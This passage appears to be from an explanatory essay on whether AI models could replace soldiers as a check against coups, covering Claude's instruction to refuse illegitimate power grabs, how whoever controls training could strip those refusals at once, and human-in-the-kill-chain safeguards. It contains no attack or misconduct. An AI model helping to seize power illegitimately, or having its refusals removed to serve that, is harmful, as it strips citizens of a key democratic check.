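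The possibility that soldiers will refuse orders can deter leaders who would lose everything as a result, even though human refusal was never a reliable check. Many dictators have found enough willing soldiers, and an army that chooses which orders to obey may itself overthrow an elected government.

The scenario also requires more than current AI can do. Someone planning a coup today would still need people to guard buildings, arrest opponents and keep the electricity on. This makes the danger less urgent, though Hall's argument for setting limits early still applies.

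AI could strengthen the check that soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders. Soldiers may obey such orders because they fear prison or have families to support, pressures that a model doesn't face. Claude is instructed to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, so thousands of copies could refuse at once. But whoever controlled the model's training could remove all those refusals together, whereas a coup leader has to win over soldiers a few at a time.

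Anthropic's two contract limits would do little against someone planning a coup, who would hardly hesitate to break a contract. They are more useful against an official who wants to abuse power without openly breaking rules, because a breach gives subordinates a reason to object. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) treats keeping a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, as a partial answer to the wider danger. This preserves someone who can refuse, but one officer approving targets is a much weaker check than the many people who once had to find them, and a commander who wanted a different answer would have to replace only that officer.
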